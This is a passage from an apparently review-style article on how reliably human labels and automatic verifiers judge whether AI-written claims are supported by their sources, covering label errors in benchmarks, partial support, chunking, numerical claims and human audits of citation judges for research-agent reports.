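RAGTruth's labels changed even more. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier recheck of 408 responses raised the number of marked unsupported passages from 86 to 865. In their own recheck, two authors reviewed 1,546 disputed responses, and the number of hallucination cases rose by a factor of 1.68. Seo and colleagues, by contrast, saw no rise in unsupported claims in their RAGTruth sample. They judged single claims and had filtered out vague ones, whereas Yu and colleagues judged whole responses. The result probably also depends on which model raises the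 objections, since a strict model will find errors that the annotators missed, and a lenient one will find labels that seem too strict.

### Agreement between annotators

Most datasets report how often annotators agreed, but agreement is a weak guide to how many labels are wrong. BEGIN and VitaminC have almost the same agreement, about 0.7, although the recheck found more than twice as many wrong labels in BEGIN. Annotators can agree because they all overlooked the same detail. When Nahum and colleagues had three minimally screened crowd workers judge each of 400 examples, 37.9% of those that all three called consistent were labeled inconsistent both originally and after correction.

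Careful readers also miss problems. The two experts in that study agreed on 75.7% of the difficult examples at first (kappa 0.49) and on 93.2% after discussion (kappa 0.85). Of the changed labels, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other expert had noticed a problem. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to label sentences in answers based on long texts. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. They chose from four labels, so they might be more accurate with only two.

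Annotators agree more when the task requires less reading. Laban and colleagues had annotators check a summary against its document once and then judge many small edits to it. Agreement on the edits was about 0.9, compared with 0.67 for an earlier set of dialogue summaries that annotators rated from 1 to 5. The drawback is that the errors come from deliberate edits, not from a model's ordinary writing.

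### The ceiling on a verifier's score

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a verifier that matches the labels with accuracy m has a true accuracy between m − e and m + e, because only the wrong labels can make the two accuracies differ. For example, if 7% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that scores 80% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 73% to 87%.

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a perfect verifier would score 1 − e. Ambiguous claims lower this ceiling further, because they have no correct answer and a perfect verifier might match their labels half the time. In the original sample of Seo and colleagues, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the claims were ambiguous, which puts the ceiling at about 89%. The best systems of November 2026 average just under 80 on LLM-AggreFact. If the same rates held there, label problems would account for about half of the 20-point gap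 to a perfect score. This is only an illustration, because the researchers' warning applies here.

Balanced accuracy is especially sensitive to errors in the rarer label. For example, if 900 claims are labeled supported and 100 are labeled unsupported, but 30 of those 100 are actually supported, only 3% of the labels are wrong. Yet a perfect verifier would appear to have a wrong acceptance rate of 30% and a balanced accuracy of 85%. If the 30 wrong labels were instead unsupported claims among the 900 labeled supported, its balanced accuracy would be 98.3%. Measured wrong acceptance rates of around a third, which are common on LLM-AggreFact, may therefore be partly due to labeling errors, but nobody has rechecked enough "unsupported" labels in the full datasets to know how much.

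A verifier can also score above the ceiling if it shares the annotators' errors. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring the same detectors against several sets of labels. One detector, a language model with a few examples in its prompt, had an accuracy of 73.8% on the carefully checked labels. After the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, its measured accuracy fell to 65.6%. That is about what the formula for unrelated errors predicts:

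m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15 = 0.667

The same detector scored 93.0% against another set of labels, produced by a language model, although only 74.9% of those labels were right. The detector and the labeling model had made many of the same mistakes.

A low score may therefore reflect bad labels, and a high one may reflect shared mistakes or training on the test data. Rankings are even less certain. If two verifiers disagree on the mislabeled claims, correcting the labels can change the gap between them by up to twice the label error rate, or 14 points if 7% of the labels are wrong. The six leading systems of November 2026 are about one point apart, so correcting the labels could change their order.

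## Errors that researchers sorted by hand

To learn why verifiers disagree with people, several groups read individual errors and sorted them into categories. Li and colleagues did this for 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made on AttributionBench. They had prompted the model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, so each error came with a rationale that gave clues to where the comparison of claim and evidence had gone wrong.

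Li and colleagues included every error from the three datasets that had fewer than 50. From each of the other four datasets, they took 25 wrong acceptances and 25 wrong rejections.

| Category | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained details | 66.0% | The model overlooked or misread a detail, drew a false inference or missed a valid one |
| More information needed | 15.6% | The evidence was too thin or ambiguous to settle the label |
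| Label issue | 11.2% | The human label did not fit the evidence given to the model |
| Other | 7.2% | The model mishandled a calculation, the task's definition or common knowledge |

The category "details" covers numbers, dates, names, places, events and logical connections. Within this category, the model missed a detail of the claim in 43% of the wrong acceptances and drew a false inference from the evidence in 41%. In 46% of the wrong rejections it misread or overlooked part of the evidence, and in 39% it failed to make an inference or summary that a person would make easily.

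In one case, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted the claim "He was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor." The evidence describes a man who had apparently led the Party before he lost the regime's favor. GPT-3.5 matched the party leader to the important member, which is reasonable, but it also equated losing favor with becoming a traitor. A regime can turn against someone who never betrayed it, so the evidence supports only the first half of the claim.

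Li and colleagues print one example of a wrong rejection, in which the claim was that Ireland last qualified for the soccer World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, Ireland last appeared 24 years before the 2026 tournament. GPT-3.5 put that appearance in 1994 and rejected the claim. Li and colleagues classified the error as a label issue because, in their view, the evidence could not support the claim and only the full web page might. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the human label looks right and the error seems to belong with the missed inferences. Sorting errors evidently takes judgment too, and the paper doesn't report how often two people would put the same error in the same category.

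### Annotators who saw more than the model

The two middle categories, which together make up 26.8% of the errors, come from a mismatch between what the annotators and the model saw. The annotators usually had the whole web page open and copied out the passages they found useful, and the model received only those passages. Annotators also tended to judge an answer's claims in order, so they already knew whom a "he" in the third sentence referred to. Sometimes the support was spread over the whole page, so no short extract could contain it.

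In one such case, the claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The extract, from an article about that season, names the winner only as "Pickler". The annotator labeled the claim unsupported, apparently because the surname alone was ambiguous, but GPT-3.5 labeled it supported. Many readers would agree with GPT-3.5's label. Li and colleagues caution that the 26.8% does not mean a quarter of the labels are wrong, since a label can be right for the full page and wrong for the extract. A better verifier could not reliably fix these errors, because its input lacks the information that decides the label.

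Giving GPT-3.5 the user's question and the full answer as extra context had not helped, and the errors suggest why. When the model had the question, it sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence did not answer the question.

Labels can change greatly with the evidence. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) labeled 800 claims from peer reviews of machine learning papers twice, once using the discussion between authors and reviewers as evidence and once using the paper itself. Two language models assigned the labels, and a person settled their disagreements. The two sets of labels matched on only 175 claims. This case is extreme because the two bodies of evidence hardly overlap, whereas an extract at least comes from the page that the annotator read.

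### Shares of errors are not error rates

Sorting a sample of errors shows what share of them involves each kind of claim, but not how often a verifier misjudges that kind. The error rate also depends on how many claims of that kind the verifier judged correctly, and nobody read those. Suppose a verifier checks 900 simple claims and 100 claims that contain a date, and gets 5% of the simple claims and 30% of the claims with dates wrong. It makes 45 errors on the simple claims and 30 on the others, so simple claims account for 60% of the errors even though the verifier is six times as likely to misjudge a claim with a date.

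Details account for 66% of the errors. Most claims contain details that a verifier could get wrong, so a large share is unsurprising and does not show that details are unusually hard to verify.

The AttributionBench shares also differ slightly from the shares among all of GPT-3.5's errors. The published error rates imply about 920 errors, about 71% of them wrong acceptances, but wrong acceptances make up only about 57% of the sample because of the equal quotas. This affects the overall 66% more than the figures for each direction of error.

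### GPT-4's errors on search engine answers

In an earlier, smaller study, Yue and colleagues sorted all the errors that GPT-4 made when its prompt contained no worked examples. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 36 errors, about 15% of their 242 search engine examples, so each error accounts for almost three percentage points.

Overlooked details were again the largest group of errors, at 30.6%. One answer stated that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The reference described a doctor who recommended tomatoes for these complaints and published recipes for ketchup pills, but the printed extract gave no date. GPT-4 accepted the answer and repeated "in the early 1800s" in its explanation as if the date came from the reference.

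In another 22.2% of the errors, GPT-4 misunderstood the task or the labels. For example, it rejected the statement that Rockstar Games had not officially announced a release date for GTA 6, although the reference gave an estimated date and noted that there was "no official confirmation". GPT-4 seems to have looked for a company announcement, when the claim was that none existed.

Another 13.9% were mistakes in symbolic comparison, such as treating two nearly equal salaries as the same. In the remaining third, GPT-4 tended to miss clues in the context and may have judged from its own knowledge instead of the reference.

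Yue and colleagues also scored each label separately, counting correct verdicts as well as errors. GPT-4's F1 was 87.3 for supported answers and 89.6 for answers with missing information, but 45.0 for contradicted ones. When the models misjudged a contradicted answer, they most often labeled it supported. A contradicted answer usually has the same subject and wording as its source and differs in one value, so it can look more like a supported answer than an answer about something the source never mentions does.

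### Partial support

Partly supported claims, such as the one about the traitor, pose a similar problem because most of the claim matches the source. AttributionBench counts "partially support" as unsupported, so its error categories don't show how many of the 321 errors involved partly supported claims. Yue and colleagues have no label for partial support either. They chose to label the type of error rather than grade the amount of support, because they thought developers could use the type to work out what to fix.

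In WiCE, the dataset of Wikipedia sentences, annotators decided whether the source fully supported each smaller claim within a sentence. If it didn't, they highlighted the words it did not support. A claim counted as unsupported if they highlighted every word and as partly supported otherwise. A full sentence counted as supported if all its claims were supported, unsupported if all were unsupported, and partly supported in every other case.

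In the development set, 54.7% of full sentences were partly supported, compared with 18.2% of the smaller claims they were split into. In the smaller claims that were still partly supported, annotators highlighted only about a quarter of the words as unsupported, or roughly three out of 13. A verifier that relies heavily on matching words would therefore find a match for most of the claim.

People also found the labels difficult, and agreement among the WiCE annotators was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62). When no label had a majority, Kamoi and colleagues usually dropped the claim as too subjective, which removed 12.5% of the development claims. The published dataset is therefore somewhat easier than the material it came from.

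Kamoi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the sentences that annotators had identified as relevant, so that it did not have to search for them. It judged 92% of the smaller claims correctly but only 77% of the full sentences. On a separate sample, people scored 94.4% on the smaller claims and 92.0% on the full sentences. GPT-4's drop is about what one would expect if it had to judge three smaller claims correctly in a row, since 0.92³ is about 0.78. People's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because they noticed the one unsupported part more reliably when the rest of the sentence was correct.

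### Partial support made by deleting facts

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built a much larger test called CAQA, with 161,174 examples and a separate label for partial support. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. For each question, they collected the facts needed to derive the answer and had ChatGPT write them up as a citation. To make a partly supportive citation, they deleted some of the facts before ChatGPT wrote it.

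In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The citation lists Ledger among the film's stars but never mentions Patrick, so it doesn't support the claim about Ledger's role, which was the point of the question.

The next table gives F1 scores for individual labels.

| Verifier | Partial support, no worked examples | Partial support, with worked examples | Full support, with worked examples |
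|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 had the best score for partial support with and without worked examples. Verifiers often labeled partly supportive citations as fully supportive, which Hu and colleagues attribute to shared keywords. For example, a citation that contains "Heath Ledger" and the film's title looks like support even though the link to Patrick is missing.

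Training on CAQA raised the F1 for partial support above 0.90, but little of that gain carried over to other text. After training, Vicuna-13B, an open model, scored 0.92 on CAQA but 0.24 on 215 human-labeled examples from another benchmark. A little more training on examples from that benchmark raised the lower score to 0.36. The model may have learned to recognize ChatGPT's write-ups of incomplete facts, which is easier than judging support in ordinary text.

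In another test with similar results, Hu and colleagues split 200 partly supported answers into facts and measured the share of facts that each verifier accepted. People accepted 58%, GPT-4 84% and GPT-3.5 93%. The models trained on CAQA accepted only 18% to 19%, so training had made them too strict instead of too lenient. The T5 verifier from *TRUE*, which has only two labels, came closest to people at 44%.

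### The AtomCite audit

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, tested a verifier built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than the models in the CAQA tests. AtomCite checks a claim against both the text and the image of the cited page. The researchers collected 2,468 claims that contained the right answer to a question but cited a page that was not on their list of evidence pages. An automatic rule labeled all of them as citation errors.

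AtomCite's verdict with at least one of the three models differed from that label on 608 claims. Two people then judged all 608 without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Both found full support for 72.9% of the claims, so the automatic label was wrong and AtomCite was right on those. Both found partial support for 17.6%, and they disagreed on the other 9.5%. They never both found a claim wholly unsupported.

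Among the confirmed cases, AtomCite therefore missed only partly supported claims and caught every wholly unsupported one. The researchers did not count cases on which the annotators disagreed, and those could include a wholly unsupported claim that AtomCite missed.

All the errors AtomCite missed were partly supported claims, but it still caught most claims of that kind. The researchers confirmed 1,909 errors, at least 240 of which were partly supported claims. AtomCite detected 97.3% to 98.6% of the errors, depending on the model, so it missed about 27 to 52. At worst, it missed a little over a fifth of the partly supported claims.

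The clean division may not hold for other verifiers or other claims. When the same three models worked through similar steps in one long transcript, they missed 4% to 13% of the errors, including some wholly unsupported claims. All the audited claims contained the right answer, so the audit did not test invented answers. On a separate set of constructed errors that included inventions, AtomCite accepted 5% to 6% of the claims that were unsupported or only partly supported.

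### Where two labels draw the line

The two-way rule counts partial support as unsupported, but an annotator who finds nine of a claim's ten details in the source may still judge the claim supported, while another may reject it. Verifiers also need a threshold for support, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes theirs as idiosyncratic. The paper argues that a majority vote wouldn't solve this, because an average of idiosyncratic thresholds still isn't anchored to a correct answer.

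The AtomCite researchers tested a version of their system on 500 claims from AttributionBench. This version splits each claim into facts and accepts the claim only if every fact passes. Its accuracy was 70.2%, and it rejected 124 claims that people had labeled as supported. In half of these, some facts had passed and others had failed. Counting partly verified claims as supported raised the accuracy to 77.0%.

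Qian and colleagues conclude that the human labels were more lenient than their rule. But the rule is prone to false alarms. On a test they built, the splitting version wrongly rejected about 10% of supported claims with one fact, 31% of those with two and 79% of those with three or more. Some of the 124 rejections were probably plain mistakes about single facts.

A separate label for partial support avoids the forced choice, but verifiers do not always use it well. In *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two law-trained annotators checked a verifier's verdicts on 148 statements from legal answers. The verifier was good at flagging statements without adequate support (F1 of 0.84), but its choice among four labels agreed only weakly with the annotators'. For example, it labelled the claim that either party may terminate a contract for material breach "partial", on the grounds that the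 cited clause mentions breach but does not specify "either party". Whether that gap matters depends on the rest of the contract.

People can apply finer labels consistently in some settings. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims and the quotations cited for them, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.853 on 70 cases. The two *Peerify* annotators, who had detailed guidelines with worked examples, reached about 0.96 with four labels. WiCE's lower agreement with three labels suggests that adding a label does not by itself make annotators agree, though the materials differ too much for a direct comparison.

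*Verifiable by Construction* also reports two support rates: a strict rate that counts only fully supported claims, and a lenient rate that includes partly supported ones. For most of the models tested, the quotations at least partly supported the vast majority of claims but fully supported substantially fewer, a difference that a single supported-or-not score would not show.

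## Tests of paraphrase, copied wording, combined facts and numbers

Researchers have to compare claims that differ in one feature or, better, change that feature and keep everything else the same, because sorting errors by type can't show whether paraphrase or a number makes a claim harder to judge.

### Copied wording and paraphrase

Godbole and Jia measured how much each claim's wording overlaps with its source using ROUGE-2 precision, the share of the claim's pairs of neighboring words that also appear in the source.

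| Claim | Correct label | Word pairs found | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Supported | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| The bridge opened in 1934 | Unsupported | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| People have crossed the bridge since 1932 | Supported | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

A verifier that relied on overlap alone would score the wrong year far above the fair paraphrase.

The researchers grouped the datasets of LLM-AggreFact by task and divided the claims in each group into five bins, from least to most wording overlap. Verifiers caught fewer unsupported claims as the overlap rose. In the groups of summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the highest-overlap bin. All five verifiers also rejected more supported claims when the overlap was low.

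Overlap may not be the cause of this correlation. An unsupported claim that copies most of its source usually has one small error, which would be hard to spot in any wording. A supported claim with little overlap may require an inference. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that some labels are wrong, and the wrong labels may be more common in some bins than in others.

The bins also mix datasets that differ in other ways. Hobbs and Hinson say that the one-sentence summaries in AggreFact-XSum paraphrase heavily. Both of their decision models rejected more of the supported summaries in AggreFact-XSum than in AggreFact-CNN. But the summaries in AggreFact-CNN are several sentences long, so wording is only one possible reason for the gap.

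Testing verifiers on edited claims avoids these problems. If an edit keeps the meaning, the correct label stays the same, so any change in the verdict is the verifier's mistake. Godbole and Jia cite such a test by Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), *Do automatic factuality metrics measure factuality?*, which found that people could manipulate verifiers with edits that kept a claim's meaning. Wording therefore affects verdicts, but the test doesn't show how much of the pattern in the bins is due to wording.

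A verifier may also reject paraphrases because its rules are strict, even if its underlying models would accept them. For example, of 16 sampled WiCE claims that the full GauntletScore system wrongly rejected, its two decision models had both accepted nine when used alone.

### Support in distant passages

Godbole and Jia also tested the effect of chunking while keeping the model, claims and labels the same. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B can read a long source whole, so they compared its verdicts on whole sources with those it gave when they cut each source into 500-token chunks and kept the highest score. (Their appendix gives the chunk size as 500 words.)

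The next table covers only sources longer than 500 words. Its last row is the average over the 12 datasets that have such sources.

| Dataset | Wrong rejection, whole source | Wrong rejection, chunks | Wrong acceptance, whole source | Wrong acceptance, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 15.6% | 36.7% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| RAGTruth, text written from data | 19.1% | 28.5% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 7.7% | 17.0% | 75.6% | 62.2% |
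| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 9.4% | 18.0% | 36.3% | 30.4% |
| ExpertQA | 34.8% | 41.6% | 41.3% | 37.3% |
| LFQA | 5.7% | 8.0% | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| Mean of 12 | 13.6% | 20.7% | 35.7% | 31.0% |

Chunking made the verifier stricter. It rejected more supported claims on all 12 datasets, and more than twice as many on WiCE. It did not accept more unsupported claims on any dataset, even though chunking creates more chances for a mistaken match. Each chunk probably also matches less of an unsupported claim, which makes partial matches weaker.

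Average balanced accuracy fell only from 75.4 to 74.2 because the two changes nearly cancel. The share of claims that the verifier flagged as unsupported changed much more. For one system that summarized council meetings, people marked 14.0% of the claims as unsupported, while the verifier flagged 17.2% when given whole transcripts and 29.1% when given chunks.

To check whether separated evidence was the cause, the researchers measured how much overlap each claim lost through chunking. For example, if six of a claim's eight word pairs occur somewhere in the source but no chunk contains more than four, the overlap falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Among claims that lost overlap, chunking changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change occurred in fewer than 5% of cases. Among claims that lost no overlap, fewer than 10% of verdicts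 changed on 9 of the 11 datasets.

Chunking may explain much of the weakness of small verifiers on WiCE. MiniCheck-FT5, which has to split sources into chunks, wrongly rejected 48.7% of the supported claims in the full WiCE development set. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly rejected 15.7% with whole sources and 35.7% with chunks. Chunking thus raised its rate by 20 percentage points, compared with the 33-point gap between the two models when Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B used whole sources.

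Verifiers that read a source whole also score lower on long sources. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of about 80 on sources under 200 words and between 74 and 75 on sources of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets differs between these length bands, so length may not be the only cause.

### Facts that have to be combined

Some claims can be verified only by combining several facts, even when all the facts fit in one input. Two of the datasets that Seo and colleagues rechecked focus on such claims. Hover has claims that draw on several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench collects complex claims from nine benchmarks, some of which use financial tables or structured data. The table gives macro-F1 on the cleaned labels.

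| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact claims | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with worked examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on Adversarial NLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

MiniCheck-7B is 3.4 points behind o1 on both the LLM-AggreFact claims and SciFact, but 10.4 points behind on Hover and 15.8 on CoverBench. The paper's appendix gives higher scores for the same verifiers, with gaps of 11.1 points on Hover and 18.5 on CoverBench. Hover is better evidence about combining facts, because CoverBench also tests whether a model can read a table. Even on Hover, the gap doesn't isolate skill at combining facts, because o1 and MiniCheck-7B also differ in general ability and in their instructions.

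The last two rows of the table make a fairer comparison. Seo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 57,000 examples from Adversarial NLI, then trained another copy on the same examples plus 25,200 synthetic ones that require several steps. They call the second model ClearCheck. To make the extra examples, a larger model repeated three steps:

1. It extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs."
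2. It asked a question about that fact, such as "What is a computer program?"
3. It retrieved another article, in this case the one on computer programs, and answered the question from it.

The model then combined the collected facts into a statement that the articles support only together. To create unsupported examples, the procedure removed some of the articles or changed a detail of the statement.

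The extra data raised the score by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover, but by only 0.3 on the LLM-AggreFact claims. The gain on Hover closes a little over half of the gap to o1. Small verifiers are therefore weak partly because they lack suitable training examples, and this would have been hard to see from LLM-AggreFact alone. Each of the two harder sets has fewer than 300 claims, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

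ClearCheck's score depended on training with written reasoning as well as on the new examples. The model learned from two answers to every example, a bare verdict and a verdict preceded by written reasoning. It scored 83.8 overall, compared with 80.9 for a version trained only on bare verdicts and 81.1 for the model without the multi-step data. Once trained, ClearCheck did equally well with and without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning seems to have helped more during training than at the time of the verdict.

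### Inserted errors of known types

Bai and colleagues used a more controlled method to build the InFi-Check-FG benchmark. Language models wrote summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, then inserted one error of a chosen type into a copy of each. After filtering, the benchmark had 267 texts with an error and 252 without.

The published accuracies are easy to misread because they count an answer as correct only if it identifies the exact type of error. Labeling a swapped name as a wrong action, for example, counts as a failure. The paper's confusion matrices show separately whether a model detected an error and whether it classified the error correctly. In the next table, "missed" means that the model found no error. Each model received one worked example, and the missed cases exclude the few unreadable answers.

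| Inserted error | Texts | GPT-4o named the type | GPT-4o missed | DeepSeek-V3.2 missed | o3 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action or relation | 85 | 84.7% | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong person or thing | 21 | 61.9% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong circumstance, such as a time or place | 29 | 44.8% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong reference, such as a swapped pronoun | 64 | 75.0% | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Reversed link between events | 30 | 0% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
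| Added information | 38 | 94.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o labeled fewer than half of the wrong circumstances correctly, but it detected an error in every case with a readable answer. Reversed links were hard to both detect and label. For example, if a source reports that a bridge closed after a flood, a claim that the flood came after the closure changes only the order of events and uses almost the same words. The three models missed between 39% and 60% of these errors, but they missed none of the added information, which has no match in the source.

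InFi-Checker-Qwen, a verifier trained on this kind of error, missed only one reversed link and one wrong person or thing. It wrongly flagged 30 of the 252 correct texts, while GPT-4o flagged 20.

These rates may not hold for errors that arise naturally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the inserted errors, and the prompts told them which type to produce. On FRANK, a set of summaries with human labels for the same error types, GPT-4o identified 14% of the cases of added information, compared with 95% of the inserted cases. InFi-Checker-Qwen's average score fell from 92 on the inserted errors to 39 on FRANK. The FRANK scores are somewhat too low because one summary can contain several errors and a model usually names only one.

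### Numbers

InFi-Check has no separate category for numbers. It counts an invented number as added information, for example, so its results don't show how often verifiers misjudge numbers. Numbers are hard to judge partly because the correct verdict can depend on how exact the claim is meant to be.

Suppose a source gives the weight of a sample as 1,000.3 grams, and an answer reports it as 1,000. The correct label depends on the wording:

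- "About 1,000 grams" is supported.
- "1,000 grams" is debatable. Most readers would accept it as rounding in a news story, but perhaps not in a laboratory record.
- "Exactly 1,000 grams" is unsupported.
- "No more than 1,000 grams" is also unsupported, even though the difference is only 0.03%.

A program that requires identical figures would reject all four. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, use a more tolerant rule in their study of numbers. It accepts a claimed value v if the source has a value u that rounds to it:

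|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here d is the number of decimal places in the claim. The difference in this example is 0.3, so a claim of 1,000 passes because d is 0 and the tolerance is 0.5, while a claim of 1,000.0 fails because the tolerance is 0.05. Their own program skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years. The rule would still pass "exactly 1,000" and "no more than 1,000", because it ignores the words around the figures.

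Verifiers differ widely in how they treat rounding. About 16 of the ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues set aside involved numerical precision. Without worked examples, o1 accepted all of them, while MiniCheck-7B accepted five. GPT-4o accepted 14 when the instruction allowed strong implication, and nine when it was given worked examples and a stricter instruction. The claims have no agreed answer, so these counts are not error rates.

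GauntletScore's number rule compared figures on a large scale. Hobbs and Hinson adopted it because it helped on the development set. On the benchmark, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims (0.47% of all supported claims) and correctly rejected 29 unsupported ones (0.45% of all unsupported claims), so it would leave balanced accuracy almost unchanged if all the claims were pooled. Hobbs and Hinson warn that the rule's effect on their published average, which weights the datasets equally, can't be determined from the counts alone.

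A number can also match the source and still be wrong for the claim, as when a repair bill is reported as a construction cost. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this in papers written by AI research agents, where the source is the result files from the agent's own experiments. They labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were somewhere in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source in the files.

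Checking only whether a figure appears in the files is a poor test, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a model component. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

The researchers built a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. To guard against chance matches, it repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different values. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. At the strictest setting, the program accepts a number only if its match is good enough and better than that of every altered value.

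People judged 78 of the 85 numbers that the program accepted to be correctly attributed. But the program accepted only 23% of all the claims, and most of those it left undecided were also correct. In a comparison on 129 claims, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the relevant passage and the three best-matching entries from the files. It accepted more of the correct numbers than the program did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

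These result files can hold thousands of entries with similar labels, so misattribution may be less common when the source is an ordinary web page. Financial reports and scientific tables pose some of the same difficulty, because many of their figures differ only in the year, group or measure they describe.

### The most common error

Overlooked or misread details have the best evidence as the largest group of verifier errors. They came first in the errors that Li and colleagues and Yue and colleagues sorted, and Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 68 clear model errors from their recheck:

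| Error | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a detail of the claim | 47.1% | 32 |
| Misinterpreted the evidence | 36.8% | 25 |
| Generalized too far | 8.8% | 6 |
| Made a numerical error | 7.3% | 5 |

The three studies used different models and defined their categories differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. The 68 cases are also a selected group, because they had passed the recheck's automatic filters.

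There is much less evidence on numbers. Seo and colleagues found about five numerical errors, and Yue and colleagues found about five mistakes in symbolic comparison. With so few errors, we can't tell whether numbers are rarely a problem or few of the claims contain them. The evidence on reversed links comes from 30 synthetic texts in one benchmark, so the high miss rates could be quite different for errors that models make in ordinary use.

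## Human audits of citations in research reports

Research agents search the web or the scientific literature and write long reports that cite what they found. A sentence in these reports may summarize several technical papers, so verifiers' error rates on news summaries or search engine answers may not apply. Several groups have therefore had people check a verifier's verdicts on text from these agents.

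Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested the LLM judge used in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. Agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research, Elicit and Perplexity answer the questions with cited reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the citations. Fifteen researchers in language processing and AI assessed 80 randomly assigned claims. They saw each claim with its citations and excerpts from the cited sources, but apparently not the judge's verdict. They were instructed to label a claim "fully supported" only if the sources backed every aspect of it.

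The researchers and the judge agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the 80 claims, which leaves about 25 disagreements. In 85% of these, or about 21, the judge accepted the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. The judge's estimate of the share of fully supported claims would therefore be about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers'. Calculating the judge's wrong acceptance rate would also require the total number of claims that the researchers rejected. Because the sample is small, the 69% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The researchers and the judge agreed on whether a given citation backed its claim in 75% of cases.

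Much of the disagreement came from Elicit's claims, which the researchers often found confusing. Without them, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on citations. If Elicit wrote a sixth of the claims, for example, agreement on full support for its claims was only about 39%. Hwang and colleagues had converted all the reports to a common format, which they think may have made people rank Elicit's reports lower. The conversion could also have made Elicit's claims harder to judge. But Hwang and colleagues excluded Elicit after seeing the results, so 69% is the fairer figure for agreement on full support across all the systems.

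### Annotators' expertise

In a separate experiment, the same group varied how well annotators knew the subject. They hired five experts, four of them with doctorates. In the near-expert round, four of the five worked with existing questions close to their field. In the deep-expert round, all five wrote questions about topics they knew very well. For each report, the expert picked five to eight central claims and checked their citations. The group then compared reports in pairs to see whether the expert's ratings and the judge's scores ranked each pair the same way, including ties.

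For the share of claims with full support, the expert and the judge agreed on 63.3% of pairs in the near-expert round and 53.3% in the deep-expert round. For the share of citations that supported their claims, they agreed on about 50% of pairs in both rounds. Hwang and colleagues suggest that deep experts have more specific expectations of how thoroughly a source should back a claim. If so, some of these disagreements are not errors by the judge, because the standard is an ordinary reader's judgment rather than a specialist's.

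The evidence for an effect of expertise is weak. The percentages correspond to 38 of 60 pairs and 40 of 75, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two rounds also used different questions, and the second replaced Elicit with another agent, Falcon. In both rounds the experts often picked different claims than the judge did, so the group ran the study of 80 fixed claims.

Experts do not always stand by their labels, either. The group showed them 151 disagreements with the judge over whether passages were relevant to the question, with the judge's reasoning where available. The experts kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

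Many benchmarks validate their judges by asking people which report they prefer, but this is a poor test of citation checking. In the near-expert round, the judge's scores for full support matched the experts' overall preferences in 43.3% of pairs and their citation ratings in 63.3%.

### Human and model labels at TREC

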